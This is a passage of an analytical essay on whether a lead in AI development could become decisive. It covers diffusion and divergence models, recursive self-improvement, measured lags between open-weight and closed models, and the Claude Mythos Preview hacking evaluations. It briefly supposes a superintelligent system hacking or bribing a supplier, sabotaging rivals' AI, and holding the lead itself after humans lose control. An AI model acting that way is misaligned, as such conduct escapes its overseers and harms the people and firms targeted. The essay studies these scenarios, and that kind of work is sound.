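A leader is unlikely to stop work to let a rival catch up, but it might stop improving its AI by moving all its computers from AI research to designing weapons or running cyberattacks. In Gan's main case, the follower would then draw level in 12 months, and the lead would become too small to be decisive before that. Pimpale estimated that preparing a disarming nuclear strike would take two to five years.

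The leader could instead slow down and use only some of its computers for other purposes. Suppose that it moves at a steady pace ν. The gap then changes by ν − a − δG each month, and it settles where the three terms balance:

G* = (ν − a)/δ

If the leader's speed, ν, is at least as large as a, the speed of the follower's own research, this balance is never negative and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. Gan calls this the overtaking threshold.

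With the numbers above, the leader normally advances nearly 17 points a month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4. The leader could therefore slow to about a fifth of its normal speed and stay ahead for good, but its lead can shrink until it is no longer decisive. At half speed, the gap would shrink from 100 points towards 37, and if the leader then halted, the follower would need about seven months to catch up instead of 12.

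In Gan's full model, the leader normally uses 50% of its compute to make its AI more capable, but can cut this to about 0.86% without losing the lead. If the leader cuts it to 0.5% and puts more compute into safety research, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The threshold is this low partly because Gan assumes square-root returns to research, so a quarter of the compute still gives half the speed. It is also low because the follower's research moves at only 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date. If that figure were 42%, the same calculation would put the threshold at nearly 9%.

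### What happens when research speeds up

Gan's equation can also help answer the question that Kokotajlo got wrong, whether a lead in months shrinks when progress accelerates. If the leader's pace doubles in the same race, with a gap of 100 points and a raw lead of six months, the result depends on why it doubled. The table shows where the gap would settle in three cases.

| Reason for the doubling | Capability gap | Raw lead | Catch-up time after a halt |
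|---|---|---|---|
| No doubling (starting case) | 100 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| Both projects do research twice as fast, but copying is no faster | 200 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| Research and copying are both twice as fast | 100 points | 3 months | 6 months |
| Outside research gives both projects the same extra progress | 100 points | 3 months | 4 months |

If AI speeds up research but not copying, the lead stays the same length and is worth twice as much, which is close to what Kokotajlo first expected. If copying speeds up too, the leader gains nothing. Kokotajlo compares the leader and follower to two cars, with outside research as the wind. Outside research leaves the gap unchanged but halves the raw lead. It shortens the catch-up time even more, because it keeps helping the follower after the leader stops.

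There are arguments for both of the first two cases. Hiring someone away from a rival, or placing a spy in its offices, takes about as long however good AI becomes. But a follower can use AI to figure out how a leaked method works. It can also copy by distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which is mostly computation. Different kinds of diffusion would probably speed up by different amounts, so δ is unlikely to stay constant through a takeoff.

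### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan's main case relies on two figures that no one has measured. Both come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for slowing American AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo. The group judged that the United States was about four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development halted. It said catching up would take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

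Gan took six months and 12 months from these judgments and worked backwards to a diffusion share of about 80%. That share isn't evidence that catching up takes a year, because Gan assumed as much to calculate it. An independent estimate of how much followers learn from leaders could test the one-year figure, as could a case in which a leader stopped and a follower kept going. Measured gaps between AI developers can test the raw lead but not the catch-up time, because the leaders in those comparisons kept advancing.

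The 18-month takeoff also comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that compute doubles every six months, that research output grows with the square root of compute, and that AI at the top of the scale makes research ten times as productive as AI at the bottom. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's capabilities. When Gan doubled the length of the takeoff and fitted the model to the same lag and catch-up time, the diffusion share hardly changed.

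The assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month may matter more. It fits knowledge that leaks steadily through papers, departing employees and model outputs, but not the theft of a finished model, which could close most of the gap in a day, or a secret that stays safe for two years and then leaks all at once. Gan's model also includes only two projects. A third could pass knowledge to the follower or overtake both.

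### Compute as a source of lasting leads

If knowledge spreads easily, a leader needs some advantage that rivals can't copy. In *Why America wins*, the AI Futures Project argues that this advantage is compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. The best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022, American export controls have limited sales to China, though Chinese companies have evaded them through loopholes and smuggling.

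The essay defends a scenario in which China is only three to six months behind the United States through 2028, even though the United States has five times as many chips. One reason is that many companies share the American chips, and a project benefits only from the chips it has. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5% to 10%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China pools 10% of the world's compute in one national project. The essay's forecast for the largest American project is 15% to 20%.

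If both sides double their compute every six months, as Gan assumes, a project with half the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in six months. A project with two-thirds as much needs about three and a half months, and one with a fifth needs 14. The forecast of 10% against 15% to 20% therefore implies a delay of about three and a half to six months, almost the same as the lag in the scenario. Stealing secrets shortens this delay only if they include ways to get the same results with less compute. Otherwise, the follower still has to wait for chips. The delay lasts as long as the follower's compute grows no faster than the leader's.

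The AI Futures Project also considered whether China could make up for its shortage of chips with more researchers. It modelled a case in which AI increased the number of researchers a thousandfold, each as good as the best human. Research became only 25 times as fast, because the researchers had to share the same computers for their experiments. The project concluded that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make almost no difference. This seems too strong. If returns to talent followed a constant power law fitted to this result, two to four times the talent would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. By comparison, five times the compute would make it 2.2 times as fast under Gan's assumption of square-root returns.

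How long the compute advantage lasts depends partly on policy. According to the essay, with weak enforcement of export controls, the American lead would be slight in 2027 and close to zero by 2030. Strict enforcement might preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later, because China would take longer to build its own chip industry. The essay accepts that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion did not happen until the 2030s. Its chip shares are estimates for 2024, so they are weak evidence about the balance at the end of 2026.

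Compute figures for 2024 raise a doubt about Gan's main case, in which a follower six months behind needs a full year to catch up. That result requires the follower's own research to be as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. China's total compute in 2024 was about 20% of the American total, and DeepSeek's was about 7% of Google's. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, and the follower uses its chips as well as the leader does, those shares would give it 45% and 26% of the leader's research speed. In Gan's model, followers at 42% and 27% of the leader's speed, also starting six months behind, caught up in 7.6 and 9.1 months. A full year is possible if Chinese developers get much less out of each chip or spread their chips over many projects. Otherwise, the catch-up time is probably closer to the initial six-month lead.

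### Why it is easier to follow

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that compute can keep a leader far ahead. They cite Brundage and Werner's argument that adding compute and data brings diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. Each further improvement takes the leader more compute and data, while a follower can still make improvements that take less. The follower can also distil the leader's models through the interface that paying customers use. Rivals might also steal the models or sabotage the leader's work.

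This is a good reason to expect followers to stay close, but less reason to expect them to catch up. Copying can take a follower only as far as the frontier, and in Gan's equation diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes, so a follower that depends on copying will tend to stay some distance behind a leader that keeps advancing. Selling access makes distillation easier, so a leader could slow its rivals by keeping its best models to itself, although it would lose the income.

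Diminishing returns may not last, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better algorithms might let a leader avoid the rising cost of compute and data. If each new AI found even better algorithms, progress could be fast enough to create a large lead, unless the improvements soon became harder to find. They call this a key uncertainty.

They argue that an intelligence explosion might not give any country a decisive advantage, because people would be more likely to lose control of AI that was improving so quickly. Losing control is a serious danger for the leading project, but it doesn't help rivals catch up, and the AI itself might then hold the lead.

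## When a lead feeds on itself

In Gan's model, copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the gap levels off if the leader keeps a steady pace. It can widen without limit only if something else enlarges it by a bigger share each month than copying closes. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) looked for such forces in a model of two rival economies.

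Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" for a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself. The income gap keeps widening, and the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers to the direction of the gap rather than its size, so a leader 10% richer than its rival can have a decisive economic advantage while one ten times richer may not. Sytsma adds that the leader may still be unable to coerce anyone, so the claim is weaker than Bostrom's.

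### Three gaps and three loops

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in technology (how capable its AI is), deployment (how widely its economy uses AI) and hardware (the computers, data centres and energy to run it). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.7 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. Once the head start is over, the yearly changes are:

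change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each λ is the yearly rate at which one of the three gaps would change by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and catches up, and at −0.14 it would halve in about five years. β measures learning from deployment, since AI in wide use produces data and experience. ρ measures the extra use that better AI attracts, and μ measures the extra hardware that higher income pays for. If deployment outgrows hardware, the shortage holds deployment back, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the computers to run.

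Sytsma considers both fast and slow capital adjustment. When it is fast, investment moves to where productivity is higher, and the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. When it is slow, each side builds up capital from its savings, so the income gap takes longer to open.

A lead can feed on itself in three ways. One is that AI improves itself, which makes λx positive, so a larger technology gap grows faster. In this model, a positive λx always makes the two economies diverge.

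The "development flywheel" needs no self-improvement. Wide use makes the AI better, and better AI gets wider use. As long as hardware is plentiful, the economies diverge if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop. The right side measures how quickly the two gaps fade, and it is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers.

If hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income. Income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income. The economies then diverge if

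βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect it, because the follower has less income to spend on hardware.

Sytsma illustrates the model with invented cases. In the "scaling wall" case, all three λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The loop's strength, βρ, is 0.005, far below the threshold of 0.0625, so the lead disappears. In the "development flywheel" case, the λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop's strength is 0.81, far above the threshold of 0.04, so the lead grows even though each gap would fade quickly by itself. With scarce hardware and a μ of 0.1, the comparison is 0.09 against 0.02, so the lead still grows.

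The table shows how fast the gaps would eventually change in these two cases and in a third with more moderate values, the "stable gap". The figures follow from Sytsma's equations, assuming capital adjusts quickly.

| Case | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Gaps halve every 3.9 years | Gaps halve every 3.1 years |
| Stable gap | Gaps double every 5.2 years | Gaps halve every 32 years |
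| Development flywheel | Gaps double every year | Gaps double every 4.5 years |

Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio. A leader that was three times as rich becomes nine times as rich.

Hardware matters more in these cases than their names suggest. If the leader starts with equal advantages in all three areas, deployment in the flywheel case outgrows hardware almost at once, and the lead then depends on reinvestment. But a lead can last a very long time without feeding on itself. In the stable-gap case, only the hardware shortage prevents divergence, and the lead shrinks so slowly that a government planning 20 years ahead might as well treat it as permanent.

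### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start and speed of investment. The leader had an outside advantage in all three areas during the head start, and that advantage then faded. The table shows the results after 20 years.

| Head start | Converging | Diverging, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap of 100-fold or more | 100-fold or more with slow capital adjustment |
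|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The first three columns of percentages show results for fast capital adjustment. A longer head start made divergence more severe but no more frequent. About a fifth of the runs converged whether the head start lasted three months or two years. The differences are no larger than chance would produce in samples of 500.

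This result follows from the form of the equations. Every term is proportional to a gap, so doubling all the initial gaps doubles every later gap but cannot turn a shrinking gap into a growing one. Real competition may have thresholds, such as a lead so large that customers or investors abandon the follower. Sytsma also notes that followers might catch up faster when they are further behind, and the gap would then stop growing at some large but finite size.

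A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader's economy has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income. In the diverging runs that fell short of 100-fold, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years, which few people would call decisive.

In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, though a few runs took only three years. A project that is six months ahead would need some other way to hold off its rivals while these feedback loops widened its lead.

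### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. In about 62.5% of runs the value was positive, which made AI self-improving and divergence certain before the simulation began. More than half of the remaining runs converged.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that automating AI research could make this three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a factor of four, assumed that half of the extra progress mattered for technology in general and that a quarter of that would remain after copying, and got 0.53.

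This calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research, but a follower six months behind would soon do the same. It also gives the amount the leader adds to the gap each year, whereas λx is proportional to the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

A 100-fold gap was much more common in runs where AI was self-improving. It appeared in 1,942 of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-improvement, or about 78%, and in 82 of the roughly 1,500 without it, or about 5%. Self-improvement was therefore present in 96% of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Nearly all of the 82 runs without it depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two depended on the flywheel alone.

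Someone who gave self-improving AI a 10% chance but accepted Sytsma's other ranges would therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%. If they gave self-improving AI a 90% chance, that figure would rise to about 70%. Some of the other ranges are also guesses, because Sytsma had no data for β or ρ and let each vary between 0 and 1.

Sytsma also left out alliances, third countries, trade between the two economies and the danger of losing control of the AI, and assumed that AI could replace human labour completely. The model describes income, which doesn't translate directly into power over a nuclear-armed rival.

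### Whether a follower can act late

Sytsma replayed the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, starting when the leader was five times as rich and adding policies to hold it back. "Full-stack denial" limits the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows both its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of third countries' markets.

| Policy, at its strongest | 100-fold gap averted, with self-improving AI | 100-fold gap averted, without it |
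|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs with self-improving AI, when strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed it by an average of only 1.3 years. Starting earlier helped, and very early denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of these runs.

The contrast partly reflects how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn a positive value negative only if the value was below 0.06, which is true of 12% of the positive range. A policy that cut the leader's research much more sharply would have done better. The figure of 92.8% also comes from only about 80 runs. Sytsma doesn't explain how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's supplies. The follower would need to control something the leader could not buy or make elsewhere.

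### Whether the AI loop is strong enough yet

So much depends on self-improvement that its present strength matters more than any of the simulated percentages. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and computers stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

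- how much more efficient algorithms become for each 1% of growth in research effort;
- how much more capable AI adds to research effort;
- how much more efficient algorithms add to AI's capability.

If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If it is less than 1, the effect dies away, although AI still speeds up research.

They measured capability on an index from the research group Epoch AI and calculated that each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, about 60% of that threshold. They found that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The estimate rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

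Compute is a second way for a lead to feed on itself. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly already happening within individual companies. The process resembles Sytsma's hardware loop, in which the United States starts with a large advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's and argues that this advantage will matter more as AI improves, because chips can then run both AI researchers and AI workers. The AI Futures Project's compute shares for 2024 implied a ratio of about five.

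Sytsma kept λx constant for 20 years, but self-improvement may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to check and then has to wait for the rest. If a piece of software runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, even a much more intelligent AI can at most double that efficiency.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the same point with a number like the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

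R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain which survives testing and gets into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Gains build on one another while R is above 1. In one of Burtsev's invented scenarios, R begins at 1.5, peaks at about 2.1 and falls to 0.6 by the time AI reaches the level he labels superintelligence. The leader would then slow down while its followers were still advancing rapidly, and they could start to close the gap. A new scientific idea might restart the process.

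Burtsev also shows that progress across a field can feed on itself even when the leader's own progress does not. Suppose that two developers each have an R of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1, so the field's progress feeds on itself. If one developer keeps its improvements secret, the combined R falls to 0.7, even if that developer still learns from the other. A leader in such a field that hid its work to protect its lead would therefore also stop the self-amplifying progress it hoped to exploit.

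### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also pull away because growth across its whole economy leads to more growth. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone.

Economies have usually grown exponentially, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects AI and robots to change this, because a country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would become faster than exponential, with the growth rate itself rising as the economy expanded. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration. His illustration uses the formula

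Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Suppose that one bloc starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40. When the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached 60. When the larger has 600, the smaller has 100, and when the larger has 6,000, the smaller has only 118. The larger bloc's share of the total has risen from 60% to 98%, though both followed the same rule.

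Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow them. The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest could trade freely with one another and outgrow it as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could pass half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

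No country makes everything it needs, and chips in particular depend on suppliers in many countries, so a leader that stopped trading with the rest of the world would lose output. Davidson replies that it could separate its economy gradually or accept a temporary loss. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of what was left. With economies doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

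Davidson finds diffusion a much stronger objection. The leader's own companies would help followers catch up, because AI that can think but not lift things is most valuable where there are workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. If American companies sold AI to German factories, the new robots would be built in Germany, and those robots would build the next ones there. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an alliance extending today's export controls against authoritarian countries, but he also considers the possibility that it would come from a small group that had seized power.

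### Seizing what nobody owns

Davidson's second argument is that a country that outgrew the others could keep its lead by taking resources that no one yet owns, above all in space. Without them, it would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an advantage that others could not remove by copying its technology.

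Davidson distinguishes two possible effects. If each country claimed space in proportion to its economy, a country with 90% of world output would make its temporary share permanent but not increase it. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60% might end up with more than 99%. He leaves open which is more likely. Rivals who saw this coming would have good reason to interfere, and the leading country would have to reach space while it was still ahead.

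### Whether a lead of months is enough

Davidson also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. It would have to own more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined before a rival matched its AI. He puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion and then doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he expects that soon after AI reaches human level, physical capital will take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after the same nine months. He calls the idea unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

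Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in a public exchange after the essay appeared. Kokotajlo thought that a lead of months might be enough even for a small country, provided that no one attacked or blockaded it. He argued that people would still take months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then the leader would have made it obsolete. Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and he saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, where people start with more clues.

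Kokotajlo and Davidson had been picturing different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligent AI, and he accepted that copying would be nearly as fast as invention if everyone had it. Davidson accepted that AI six months behind might be too weak to copy the leader's products in time. But he pointed out that followers would soon have equally good AI once software stopped improving. If building up industry took many more years, they would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the industrial buildup to overlap with the software improvements, so that the leader would already have most of the world's useful capital by then.

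Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast factories can build more factories. If the rest of the world's stock did not grow, a country with a quarter of the world's physical capital could overtake everyone else combined in six months by doubling its stock about every four months. A company starting with $1 trillion of capital would have to double it every three weeks to do the same.

Existing firms might also refuse to help. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent system could buy the firm, hack it, bribe its staff or find a way around it. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals' AI, turning a lead of months into one of years. By the end, Davidson rated a company's chances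 higher than he had at first, mainly because its AI would be far beyond human level by the time software improvements ran out, but he would still have bet against it.

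## How long AI leads have lasted so far

No project has yet held the kind of lead that Kokotajlo and Davidson were arguing about. Up to late 2026, the leads that companies and countries had in AI were usually three to ten months long. This fits the AI Futures Project's judgment that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic has proposed as a goal. These are raw leads, not catch-up times, and the figures depend heavily on which models one compares and on which tests.

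### How to measure a lag

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, such as a set of mathematics or programming problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. To measure China's lag behind the United States on each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and found the last date when the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time between the two dates.

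From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese AI models lagged behind the American frontier by an average of 7 months, with individual lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. American companies made every frontier model in that period. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had still not surpassed o3, which OpenAI released in April of that year.

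Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI found that between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months.

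Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6. Closed models had passed that score on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average over several months is more useful than the lag on any one date.

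The average of four months also depends on a lenient rule. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random selections of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably slightly worse can pass. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The difference in scores could imply an even longer gap. It averaged eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

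### What the measurements miss

A developer can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, or on very similar ones, and raise its score without making it much better at anything else. This is harder with a private benchmark, whose creators keep the questions secret. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The lag is therefore longer on private benchmarks, and it may also be longer in everyday work than the index suggests.

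Companies may also use their best models internally for months before outsiders can test them. If a leader holds its models back for three months and a follower releases its own at once, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of seven. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the acceleration is plain once its internal models are included. It also quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. Comparisons between models do not measure that advantage.

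Third, once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the scores no longer show even a large lead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. All three problems tend to make a lead look shorter than it is.

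### Lags in hacking

A narrow lead might matter soonest in hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lead there directly. In mid-2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

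AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to control fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI had not tuned its set-up for the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

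The open-weight models were also much cheaper. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 but only $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro did not get as far, but a fixed budget would buy about 70 times as many attempts. The extra attempts would help only with steps that the model sometimes gets right.

By October 2026 Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it was the best open-weight model at hacking and was six to seven months behind the closed models. The same source reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

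| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 by a stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
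| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures show no clear trend. The lag in general ability grew slightly. The lag in hacking shrank and then perhaps grew again, but AISI and Epoch used different hacking tests.

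### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic briefly had a lead that it thought dangerous. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave access to only about 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership to secure important software. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before anyone else had a comparable model. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic expected others to take another 6 to 18 months to catch up.

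Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking ability. Before April 2025, no model could do any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

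OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI found that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Axios reported that it beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks. Anthropic had expected its lead to last at least six months, but it appeared to have lasted about two weeks.

That impression was partly wrong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had used an early version, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5, but the Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. AISI probably used the early version in its first tests, since the stronger one later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two companies' models.

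Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw. By this measure, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. If OpenAI's later models improved at the trend rate, they would have reached the level of Mythos Preview in early August. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would then have been about four months, although the intervals also allow for no lead or one of nearly a year.

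Other companies were further behind. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time, while Muse Spark, which Meta released one day after Anthropic's announcement, scored zero. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 37%. By October, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone could download, was at about the level closed models had reached in March or April, just before or around the time of Mythos Preview.

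### What defenders did with the time

The Glasswing partners found many flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (trial attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no wholly new kinds of flaw.

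It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already checked the program with other AI tools. Mythos Preview's main advantage in defence may have been that it could test a suspected flaw by writing a working attack, which saved people from chasing false alarms.

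A head start also helps only if users receive the patches. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had worked out flaws in Firefox from published patches and built working attacks on six releases before the patches reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Why the lead was not decisive

Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview to force its rivals to do anything, disarm a state or stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not tell in April whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Even a model that could defeat those systems would have given Anthropic subnuclear dominance at most.

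The lead was also too short for almost anything except a software attack, and Anthropic was subject to a government. Axios cites a report that the White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, which suggests that a company has little freedom when officials think its product matters for national security. Anthropic also used its lead to repair other people's software, which reduced what it could have achieved by attacking.

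Still, the episode shows that a model can unexpectedly jump seven months ahead of the trend in a dangerous field. Outside experts disagreed for weeks about how far ahead it was, partly because they had tested different versions. Similar confusion about a more powerful system could hide a decisive lead from the people who need to respond to it.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own research

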